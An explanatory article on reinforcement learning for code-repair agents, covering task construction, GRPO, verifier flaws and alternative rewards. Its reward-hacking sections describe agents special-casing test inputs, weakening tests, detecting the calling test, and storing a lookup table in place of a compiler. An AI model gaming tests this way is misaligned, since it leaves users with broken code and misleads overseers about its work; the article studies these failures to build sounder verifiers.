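# Reinforcement learning for debugging agents: training on fixed and recurring software failures

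## How an agent learns from a bug that has been fixed

A debugging agent is a language model that repairs software one action at a time. It might open a file, run a command or edit a line, and it reads the result before choosing the next action. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a repair, the attempt is scored, and a training program adjusts the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. Scoring is the difficult part in many fields, but it is easier for software because projects keep records of their old bugs. Once developers have fixed a bug and written a test for it, a computer can run that test on any new attempt to fix it.

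### From bug report to training task

In an invented example, an invoicing program exports its records in pages of 50. It calculates the number of pages with `return n // size`, where `//` is Python's operator for division that rounds down. A user with 101 invoices gets two pages and reports that the last invoice is missing. A developer finds the line, changes it to `return (n + size - 1) // size`, which rounds up, and adds a test that 101 invoices make three pages. A colleague reviews the change and merges it.

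The project's history now holds everything a training task needs. The code just before the merge is the starting point, and the user's report is the instruction. The developer's patch (a set of changes to the codebase's files) becomes the reference fix, which many papers call the "gold patch". The new test is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The project's older tests might check that 100 invoices make two pages and that zero invoices make zero pages. These are pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass after it. They matter even for a bug this small, because an agent might write `n // size + 1`, which gives the right answer for 101 invoices but adds an empty third page for 100.

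*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) represents such a task as a description, a codebase and a set of tests. The agent receives the description and the codebase and returns a patch. The outcome is 1 if the patched code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The resolve rate is the average outcome over a set of tasks.

The agent never sees the reference fix, which the task's builder uses to check the task. The builder runs the tests on the old code, applies the fix, runs them again, and discards the task if the expected tests do not go from failing to passing. Real tasks are much larger than the invoice bug. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. On average, the reference fix edits about 70 lines across two or three files,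 and a task has ten fail-to-pass tests in a suite of about 760. Most of the labour went into getting old code to run with the right versions of the libraries it depends on. This took about 200 hours of human work, and the team attempted it for only 11 of the 358 projects that had supplied candidate tasks.

### The loop of actions

A language model only produces text, so a program called the harness turns that text into actions. The harness shows the model the bug report and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model calls, and returns the output. This repeats until the agent submits its patch or reaches its step limit.

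*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment of the same name, built at Microsoft Research, that adds a debugger to the agent's usual tools. A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, so that the agent can inspect the values of its variables at that point. In the paper's demonstration, a short script downloads a table of Titanic passengers and crashes because the table has no column called "price". The error message does not give the right name. The agent sets a breakpoint at line 10, runs the script, prints the list of columns, finds one called "prix", and corrects the line. The example also shows why the paper models debugging as a problem with a partly hidden state. A repository is too big to read whole, and its variables have values only while it runs, so the agent knows only what its actions have revealed.

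In Microsoft's 2025 *Debug-gym* experiments, whether a debugger helped depended on the model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks from real Python projects, adding one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 37.2% to 48.4% but lowered GPT-4o's slightly, from 19.1% to 17.2%. In the post announcing the project, the team attributed the modest scores to a scarcity of recorded debugging sessions in the models' training data. But the agents without a debugger could only view files, rewrite them and run the tests. They had no shell, the general command line through which most coding agents now work.

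*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compared an agent that had a shell with one that had a debugger instead, and the shell agent solved more of the 500 human-checked repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agent solved 56.7% and the debugger agent 49.6%. With GPT-OSS-120B, they solved 56.7% and 40.3%. Both models may have had more practice with shells. Still, *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) found that three current models could locate between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults planted in short programs just by reading the code. When offered a debugger, the models opened it in at most 6.2% of runs, and more often ran a small script instead. Short programs with one faulty line are easier to debug than large systems, so these results don't show whether agents need a debugger for large systems.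 The current release of Microsoft's *debug-gym* also includes a shell, and its main agent comes with a shell, viewer, editor and submit command, while the debugger is optional.

### Eight attempts at one bug

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened in the attempt so far. The harness carries out an action drawn from those probabilities, which is why the same model approaches the same bug differently each time. The full record of one attempt, from the first action to the final patch, is a trajectory. The verifier, here the test suite, assigns each trajectory a reward of 1 or 0.

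A reward of 1 should change the policy more when the bug is hard, because success was less expected. Training therefore needs an estimate of the expected reward. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Li and colleagues call GRPO a dominant approach in training for software repair.

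For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the policy attempts the invoice bug eight times, and two attempts pass while six fail. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. They add up to 1.5, and dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

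The training program then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the two passing trajectories and lowers it for the six failing ones, in proportion to these advantages. A pass counts three times as much as a failure because passes were three times as rare. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. Some programs divide by seven where this calculation divides by eight, which would give +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. This choice scales all eight advantages by the same factor, so their order and signs don't change.

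In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a small debugging agent in nearly this way, with eight attempts at each of 32 tasks per update. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a trajectory gets that trajectory's advantage, and tool output gets none. This is crude. If a passing attempt wasted twenty steps in the wrong file, the update reinforces those steps along with the good ones. If a failing attempt found the faulty line but botched the edit, the update also discourages the steps that found the line. Useful steps can stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures.

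Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. The mean is 0, no attempt differs from it, and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from eight full attempts at a repair. Eight passes give the same result, with a mean of 1. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) derives it, is what remains after subtracting the chances of all failing and all passing:

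$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 99% for a task the policy solves half the time, 90% for one it solves a quarter of the time, and about 8% for one it solves once in a hundred.

*Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of the trajectories in a training batch had zero advantage. These also weakened the effect of the rest, because the update was averaged over the whole batch. Kim and colleagues discard groups with zero advantage and generate tasks that the current policy solves about half the time. Sometimes they need only reword the bug report. One of their tasks concerns a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. They tested three versions of the report with the same code, reference fix and tests. When the report left unclear whether the endpoints count, the resolve rate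 was 0%. When it named the method and quoted the failing input and the error message, the rate was 100%. When it described the correct behaviour in full but not the location of the fault, the rate was 50%.

The training set-up in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) partly avoids the problem because its reward also depends on the length of a successful attempt. Eight passes can therefore still earn different rewards, from which the model can learn to be brief, but eight failures all score zero whatever their length.

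### Earning the reward without the repair

An agent working on the invoice bug could also write `if n == 101: return 3`. The number 101 is in the user's report, so the agent can write this without seeing the test. The fail-to-pass test passes, the older tests still pass, and the reward is 1, but a customer with 151 invoices still loses the last one. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. GRPO scores attempts only by their rewards, so it treats this one the same as a real fix. If it is one of the two attempts that passed, it gets the same +1.73 as the other, and the policy becomes more likely to do something similar on the next bug.

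An agent can also edit or delete the tests, a blunter method that is easier to stop. Users of debug-gym can make the test files read-only, and Magnuson and colleagues restore the original test files before grading. Kim and colleagues searched their agent's trajectories for suspicious actions and had three language models vote on the results. The vote confirmed attempted hacks in 2.5% of trajectories, most of them attempts to weaken the tests, and the harness blocked every one. Locking the test files doesn't prevent the line about 101 invoices, because that line doesn't change the tests. Within the test suite, only a better test can catch it, and real suites can be too loose or wrong.

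### Other uses of an old failure

Reinforcement learning is one of three ways to use the record of a bug. The simplest is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a recorded solution. The reference fix alone offers little to imitate, since it contains the developer's final edit but none of the search that led to it. Agent developers therefore usually train on whole successful trajectories, often from a stronger model. *DeepSeekMath* describes imitation and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which each piece of training text has a coefficient that sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards it. The coefficient is always 1 in imitation, but in GRPO it follows the advantage and can be negative, so the model can also learn from its own failures. However, reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed sometimes without help, whereas imitation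 can teach it a solution it would never have found.

The third use leaves the model unchanged. The agent, or a program around it, writes a note such as "page counts in the export code must round up" and adds it to the model's input when a similar problem comes up. This technique belongs to the study of stored experience in changing codebases.

Which of the three is most useful depends on how a failure recurs. Suppose that a year later another developer rewrites the export code for speed and rounds down again. This is a regression, meaning that a later change has broken something that worked. The old test catches it at once, and a note about the old fix provides most of the solution. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) generate regressions for training by asking an agent to add a feature to a codebase and keeping the cases in which it accidentally breaks existing tests.

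Suppose instead that the program also rounds down when it lays out thumbnails in rows, and again when it uploads files in batches. The same kind of mistake keeps appearing in new places, though no old bug has returned. The test for page counts does not run that code, and the old patch does not apply to it. A note about the old bug helps only if someone wrote it in general terms and the agent recognizes the similarity. Training on many bugs is meant to make the model quicker to suspect a lost remainder wherever one might occur, but a high score on returned bugs is not evidence that it has done so.

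### Early history

Rewarding a model for passing tests is older than debugging agents. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated a code-writing model as a policy and gave each program it wrote −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1.0 if it passed them all. *RLEF* (2024) let the model see test results and try again, then gave it a single pass-or-fail reward based on tests it had not seen. Both used self-contained programming problems. SWE-Gym (Pan and colleagues) used real bugs in whole codebases, but its main result came from imitation. Training on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Larger, automatically built collections have since replaced SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, and reinforcement learning on test results has replaced much of the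 imitation. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) calls running the code the most faithful reward for such repairs. FrogNano, a 4-billion-parameter model with no stronger model to imitate, went from 39.4% to 61.5% on the same benchmark after training on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. The change of method does not explain all of the improvement over SWE-Gym, because FrogNano's score before this training was already almost twice the larger model's final score.

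## Qwen's repair tasks: tests as the reward

SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks took about 200 hours of human work. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models, gave this work to an agent and obtained 807,693 tasks, using the method described in *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At that scale, nobody can read every test before it is used as a reward. In June 2026 the team followed up with *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what such tests end up rewarding.

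### From a merged change to a reward

The repair tasks are built from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Chen and colleagues collected 33.3 million of them from 2021 to 2025. They gave priority to those linked to a bug report and dropped those that were very large, lacked tests or overlapped with known benchmarks, which left about a million.

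A language model splits each change into the reference fix and the tests that came with it. The pipeline restores the code to its state before the fix and adds the new tests. An agent then installs the libraries needed to run this old code and writes a verifier, a short script averaging 28 lines that signals success or failure with a single number. The verifier may run the developers' own tests or, if those are hard to run separately, a new test that the agent writes.

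The agent also has commands to apply and remove the reference fix, so it can try its script on both versions of the code. When the agent submits the script, the pipeline tests it on both versions too. In the invoice example, the script must fail while the code contains `n // size` and pass once the developer's line is in place. If the script doesn't do both, the agent gets the result and tries again, within a limit of around 100 turns. Retrying raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a set of held-out changes. The pipeline saves each finished task as a container, a sealed package of the code and its libraries that runs the same way on any machine.

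A script could still fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code without running either, by searching the source file for the text `(n + size - 1)`. It would then reject `-(-n // size)`, which also rounds up. The pipeline therefore has a language model inspect every script and reject those that only match text. In a trial on 320 changes, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% passed this inspection. The Qwen Team's own builder, a smaller model trained on successful builds, scored 82.5% and 78.4%.

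That builder then succeeded on 75.9% of the million candidates. The final collection also includes some changes that had no bug report, with their title and description as the instruction. It covers 52,960 projects, and a quarter of the tasks are in Python. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on tasks from the collection, after removing those that were too easy or too hard for it. The script's result was the only reward. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

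### What the two-version check leaves out

The check shows that a verifier can tell the old code from the developers' code. The check doesn't cover an agent's patch, which is a third version. It also doesn't use the bug report, although that is the only instruction the agent gets.

*The Verification Horizon* gives four real examples of flawed tasks that were not caught. In one, the whole report reads "do-while loop", but the tests also require an unrelated operator. In another, the report refers the reader to a private Slack channel, while the test checks for an integer overflow at index 64. A third report describes a plasma-physics package that cannot start without an optional library, but its tests check physics calculations, so repairing the start-up fault does not change the test result. The last report is a five-word request for code to delete a dataset, and its test requires an output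 message containing the developer's spelling mistake, so an agent that spells the word correctly fails.

Tests unrelated to the report can fail before the fix and pass after it, because developers often put several changes into one pull request and the tests may belong to a different change.

A false positive is a wrong repair that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right repair that it rejects. Under GRPO, both errors change what the policy learns. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts repaired the invoice bug and each had an advantage of +1.73. Suppose that a third attempt contains `if n == 101: return 3` and passes too. The rewards are now three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The advantages become

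$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} = +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} = -0.77$$

With a better test, the special-case patch would have failed and received an advantage of −0.58. Instead it gets +1.29, the same as the two real repairs, which would have received +1.73 with the better test. A third of the positive advantage in this group goes to a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

For the opposite case, suppose that the developer moved the page calculation into a new function called `count_pages` while fixing it, and that the new test calls this function by name, a name that does not appear in the user's report. One of the two correct attempts happens to create a function with that name. The other corrects the existing line, so the test rejects it. With one pass in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the attempt that passes gets +2.65 and the other correct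 repair gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. Training then favours a lucky guess at the name. If neither correct attempt guesses it, all eight score zero and the group provides no training signal.

A test that almost no correct repair can pass mostly wastes computing time, but if a test is too loose, the policy can learn to produce a wrong patch because the test keeps rewarding it.

### A judge for the tasks

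The Qwen Team uses an agent to judge tasks before training on them. The agent works inside each task's container, where it can read the code and tests and run commands. It grades the task on clarity, meaning whether an engineer could make a serious attempt at the repair from the report, and on alignment, meaning whether the tests check what the report asks for. Its instructions distinguish tests that are stricter than the report, which cause false negatives, from more lenient ones, which cause false positives. Several runs of the agent vote on each task.

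The team compared these votes with human labels. Precision is the share of tasks approved by the judge that people had also approved, and recall is the share of tasks approved by people that the judge also approved. The version that did best on alignment, which saw some worked examples and the reference fix, reached 100% precision and 83% recall for clarity, but 76% and 87% for alignment. The alignment percentages fit a benchmark with 47 well-aligned tasks, where the judge approved 41 of them and another 13 that people had marked as misaligned. Nearly a quarter of the tasks it approved for alignment therefore had tests that did not match the report. Without the examples and the fix, the judge approved 36 of the 47, only five fewer.

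The judge also led the team to treat repeated failure as a possible sign of a bad task. A Qwen3-Turbo model attempted each task in SWE-rebench, an earlier automatically built collection, several times. The judge found a much larger share of bad tasks among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. False negatives would produce this pattern, which also matches the task from Kim and colleagues in which an unclear report alone reduced the resolve rate to 0%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites similar evidence from an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. A trainer who mistakes such tasks for hard ones may keep them in the hope that the policy will improve, and run eight useless attempts each time one comes up. However, the judge is itself a Qwen model and might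 label some tasks unclear because they are difficult for it.

To test the filter, the team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without it. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer repair tasks, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* reports these results as training curves without final scores, so they suggest that the filter helps but don't establish by how much.

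### Three demands on a verifier

The filter reflects three general requirements that the Qwen Team sets for a verifier. Scalability means that the verifier takes few enough resources to run on every attempt in training. Faithfulness means that its verdict reflects what the user wanted rather than a narrow proxy. Robustness means that the verdict stays faithful on unusual patches and while the policy is learning to get past the verifier. In the team's view, tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are also scalable and can consider more of it, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but cannot review millions of patches.

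The team concludes from this that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy becomes more capable, so the verifier has to develop along with it. People often discover what they wanted only when they see a patch that violates it, so no test suite written in advance is complete, and training can then find behaviour that the tests don't rule out. The team's evidence includes a training run in which the policy relied more and more on shortcuts such as looking up the existing fix. A separate run with a behaviour monitor avoided this. The team also tries using developers' reactions as a richer verifier. Later sections cover both.

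The paper also draws support from Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem supports the paper's case less than it seems to, because a verifier for the invoice bug only has to judge patches to one small function, and a few well-chosen inputs may be enough for nearly all the patches an agent would write. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular fixed test stops being useful.

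### How well fixed tests hold up

Rajan's audit, which first appeared in June 2026, measured how well the tests rule out patches that don't solve the problem. It used 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Python projects astropy and django. A model received the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared those that passed with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 additional inputs.

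This comparison reduced the count of hackable tasks from 14 (28.6%) in the June version to 11 (22.4%), because in three tasks the only "exploits" that passed were the reference fix itself. The genuine exploits are crude. One astropy patch checks whether a particular test function is calling it and applies the right behaviour only then. A django patch returns the text the test expects, whatever the input.

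The 22.4% came from Claude Sonnet 4. With the same tasks, tests and instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. This directly supports the Qwen Team's claim that a verifier that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. However, a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be a reasonable repair. If only differences on inputs named in the bug report count, the figures drop to 8.2% and 21.8%. Both models were also told to cheat and shown an excerpt from the fix, unlike a policy in training. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

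Rajan therefore also looked at patches that tests had already rewarded. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open repair model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 trajectories, each of which had passed its task's tests. Rajan ran 873 patches from this set that differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the bug report describes, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be plainly wrong. Similar checks put the share at 5.4% in another repair model's training data and 2.3% in a newer set from Nvidia. Models made all of these judgements, and nobody checked them by hand. One of the wrong patches checks for the test's random-number seeds and looks up the answers in a table. False positives therefore reach training data even without any instruction to cheat, but at a rate far below what a determined attacker can achieve.

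A few per cent of leaky tests may not do much harm. Rajan cites a preregistered GRPO experiment by Chuyifei Zhang that compared training with leaky tests and training with better ones on short Python exercises. The held-out scores differed by 0.20 points. The effect could be larger in a large codebase, which leaves more room for partial repairs, but the result is a reason not to assume that a leaky test ruins the model.

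In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents work towards fixed tests without any instruction to cheat. The benchmark has 30 programs to build from scratch, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Nobody trained a model on them, and they are not repairs, but the agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. Each visible test covers one feature. Held-out tests then combine the features, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables and that it can group rows, and a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

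$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Almost every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but the held-out scores varied widely. The larger gaps between the two scores grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though the relation is loose ($R^2 = 0.21$). In the most striking case, an agent produced a 2,900-line lookup table instead of a C compiler. It had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program around the agent kept whichever version had the higher visible score.

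Stronger models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Rajan's result. The likely reason is that most of the gap isn't cheating. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap", but when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that worked alone but failed in combination. Better programmers make fewer such mistakes, so a more capable model can leave fewer faults when it tries to do the job, even if it can also find more ways to exploit a test when it looks for them. Reinforcement learning matters here because it gives the same reward for exploiting a test as for doing the work honestly.

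Adding tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the visible tests also covered combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

Some fixed verifiers have held up well. In the November version of his audit, Rajan set an agent to attack the graders of 61 scientific computing tasks for up to an hour each, and it got past none of them. He then corrupted correct outputs for 40 such tasks in known ways, and five graders accepted a corrupted output. By contrast, a single round of attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks in a version of SWE-bench Pro that its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing. Read literally, the Qwen Team's claim goes further than the evidence. How soon a fixed reward fails depends heavily on what it checks. Developers wrote the tests in merged changes to guard against one particular mistake,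 and these tests are among the easier ones to get past.

Replacing a weak test can introduce new errors. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits he had found, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix, so training on them would have penalized a correct repair. A judging model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version of the procedure kept a new test only if it passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

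### Training a model to write the test

Training could also improve the verifier. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a regression test from the bug report and another to repair the code. The test agent never sees the repair. This matters because an agent that tests its own patch may make the same mistake twice. If it overlooks empty lists, for example, both its patch and its test will ignore them. The harness accepts a test only if it fails on the old code, and then locks the test. The repair agent gets the test's output and may revise its patch up to five times.

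The test agent first imitated 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model and then trained with GRPO. Its reward uses the reference fix and up to eight earlier patches already known to be right or wrong. Balanced accuracy, $\mathrm{BA}$, is the average of two shares: the right patches that the new test accepts and the wrong patches that it rejects. Leaving aside a deduction for long trajectories, the reward is

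$$r = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{no valid test} \\ 0 & \text{passes on the old code or fails on the reference fix} \\ 0.2 & \text{correct on both, } \mathrm{BA} < 0.8 \\ 0.5 & \text{correct on both, } 0.8 \le \mathrm{BA} < 1 \\ 1.0 & \text{correct on both, } \mathrm{BA} = 1 \end{cases}$$

The second line is the same check that SWE-Universe makes. The last three lines add a penalty for false positives and false negatives, which that check lacks. Suppose there are four right and four wrong patches for the invoice bug, and a test with 101 invoices accepts all the right patches and one wrong one, the patch with the special case for 101. The test's balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875, and its reward is 0.5. If the test agent adds a case with 151 invoices, the test rejects that patch too, and its reward is 1.0.

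On SWE-bench Verified, the share of generated tests that fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after imitation and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The effect on repair depended on who wrote the test, as these resolve rates from Tao and colleagues show:

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
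| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained agent made results worse, because the repair agent changed good patches to satisfy bad tests. After training, the tests improved results. Better repair alone, before any tests are used, accounts for 7.1 points of the 11.4-point improvement from 61.2% to 72.6%. The complete system also uses more computation than the baseline.

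A repair agent trained on generated tests reached 70.9%, slightly below the 72.6% reached by one trained on the developers' fail-to-pass tests. The gap may arise because a patch that fails the chosen test receives a reward of 0.1 even if it passes the full official suite, so the agent is penalized whenever a generated test wrongly rejects a correct patch. The test agent, which was trained only on Python, also wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but for only 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

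The Qwen Team recommends developing the verifier and policy together, but Tao and colleagues trained their two agents separately. They warn that joint training could lead the agents to adapt to each other and drift away from the bug report. In their set-up, the reference fix and the labelled patches prevent this because neither agent can change them, so the standard for judging the verifier stays fixed as it learns.

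## Rewards finer than pass or fail: SWE-RL, BoostAPR and Composer 2.5

Even a faultless test suite shows only whether a patch passed or failed, so GRPO reinforces the useless steps of a successful attempt along with the useful ones. Dividing the reward among the parts of an attempt is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a 2026 post by the code editor company Cursor about its coding model, describes single attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

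Running the tests is also slow. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia models, checking a batch of 1,024 answers to short competition problems took almost 20 minutes, or seven after the team reorganized the process. A repair task needs a container with a whole codebase and its libraries. This requirement had limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 tasks.

Both problems have led researchers to look for other rewards. Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on rewards for software tasks, and they advise making a reward no more fine-grained than the reliability of the feedback justifies.

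### Similarity to the developers' fix

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, replaced the tests with a comparison of texts. The reward depends on how closely the model's patch resembles the reference fix:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{the output has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{patch}, \text{reference fix}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

`SequenceMatcher`, a tool in Python's standard library, computes the similarity as a number from 0 to 1. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then searches for further matches on either side. If $M$ characters match and the two texts have $T$ characters in total, the similarity is $2M/T$.

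Because no code runs, a merged change can become a training task without anyone installing its libraries. The team copied 4.6 million repositories, gathered 24 million merged pull requests and kept about 11 million after removing automated updates and other noise. It drew the training tasks from the remaining pull requests that linked to a bug report and changed program files. It excluded every project in SWE-bench.

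The policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received the bug report and the full text of several files, reasoned about them, and wrote its edits in a single response rather than working as a debugging agent. At first the input contained only the files the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it received. The team then added related files that needed no change. Training used GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks per update, for 1,600 updates.

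The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, at the time the best score for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. That score depends on running code, because the model wrote 500 patches for each bug and a program ranked them by running 30 tests that the model had also written. With 20 patches per bug, the score was 33.6%. In a simpler comparison, each model got the right files and one attempt. The original Llama model solved 5.4%, a version trained by imitation on the same merged changes solved 29.6%, and the reinforcement-learning version solved 34.8%. Only 12.2% of the original model's answers had the required format, so the 5.2-point lead over imitation is a better measure of the method than the rise from 5.4%.

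Formatting also explains much of a gain that surprised Wei and colleagues. After training only on bug fixes, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. When the grader accepted a second way of marking the final answer, the score rose only from 70.9% to 73.7%.

A reward of 1 for an exact copy of the reference fix and 0 for anything else worked less well. Its average was still close to zero at the end of training, because developers' patches are too varied to reproduce exactly. The similarity score distinguishes between attempts even when none is an exact match, so GRPO can learn from a group in which every attempt would fail the tests.

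However, GRPO may learn the wrong thing from such a group. Suppose the reference fix changes a line to `if n >= limit:`. One attempt writes `if n > limit:`, which is wrong when `n` equals the limit. All 13 of its characters match, and the two lines have 27 characters in total, so the similarity is 26/27, or 0.96. Another attempt writes `if not n < limit:`, which does the same as the reference for ordinary numbers. Only 12 of its characters match, and the two lines have 31 in total, so the similarity is 24/31, or 0.77.

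If a group contains four attempts of each kind, every score is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the wrong repairs get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1. A good test would reverse the signs. In a full patch, the lines both versions share bring the two scores closer together, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages remain +1 and −1. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their reward might discourage repairs that work but look different, and planned to add execution.

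### Why most systems returned to running code

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, compared two rewards for training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Python tasks of SWE-Gym. One was BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that a patch shares with the reference fix. The other was a score learned from test results. On SWE-bench Verified, the model reached 35.6% with BLEU and 38.3% with the test-based score. The difference was larger on Defects4J, a set of 835 bugs in Java projects, where the results were 13.8% and 19.2%. Rewarding resemblance to the reference fix helped in Python but not in Java, where the model had scored 14.9% before reinforcement learning.

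Correct repairs often look different from the developers' own. For 41% of the bugs the model fixed correctly, the patch had less than half its tokens in common with the reference fix, counting the distinct tokens in both.

Some later systems still assign rewards without running code. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives 1 for an exact match with the reference patch, 0 for unchanged code and −1 for a patch that cannot be parsed. For any other patch, a 72-billion-parameter model judges whether it means the same as the reference, and the reward is the probability of "yes". Training with this reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Such a judge can recognize that `if not n < limit:` is equivalent to the reference, but it can also misjudge what a patch does.

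Masud and colleagues found that execution remains the dominant reward. Where tests are available, they recommend similarity to the reference fix only as a supplement. They also warn against simply adding the two rewards, because similarity could then offset a failed test.

### Dividing the credit within a patch

BoostAPR's main idea is to reward some parts of a patch more than others. Its policy also writes each patch in one response. The policy first learns to imitate patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passed all the tests, then writes four patches for each training bug. Two reward models, each with 7 billion parameters, are trained on the test results for these four patches per bug.

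One model, $R_{\text{seq}}$, scores the patch as a whole. Its training target gives credit if the patch can be applied to the code, adds credit for the share of tests that pass, and subtracts a little for large edits. The other model, $R_{\text{line}}$, gives a score $s_\ell$ to each span $\ell$, an unbroken block of added or deleted lines. A formula turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

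$$w_\ell = \frac{\exp(s_\ell/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

Suppose a patch for the invoice bug has one span that corrects the rounding and another that rewords a log message, and $R_{\text{line}}$ scores them 1 and 0. Their shares of the reward are 0.88 and 0.12. If $R_{\text{seq}}$ gives the patch 0.8, the tokens in the rounding span split 0.70 and those in the log message split 0.10. Unchanged lines included for context receive no reward. The policy then trains on these rewards with PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, without running any tests.

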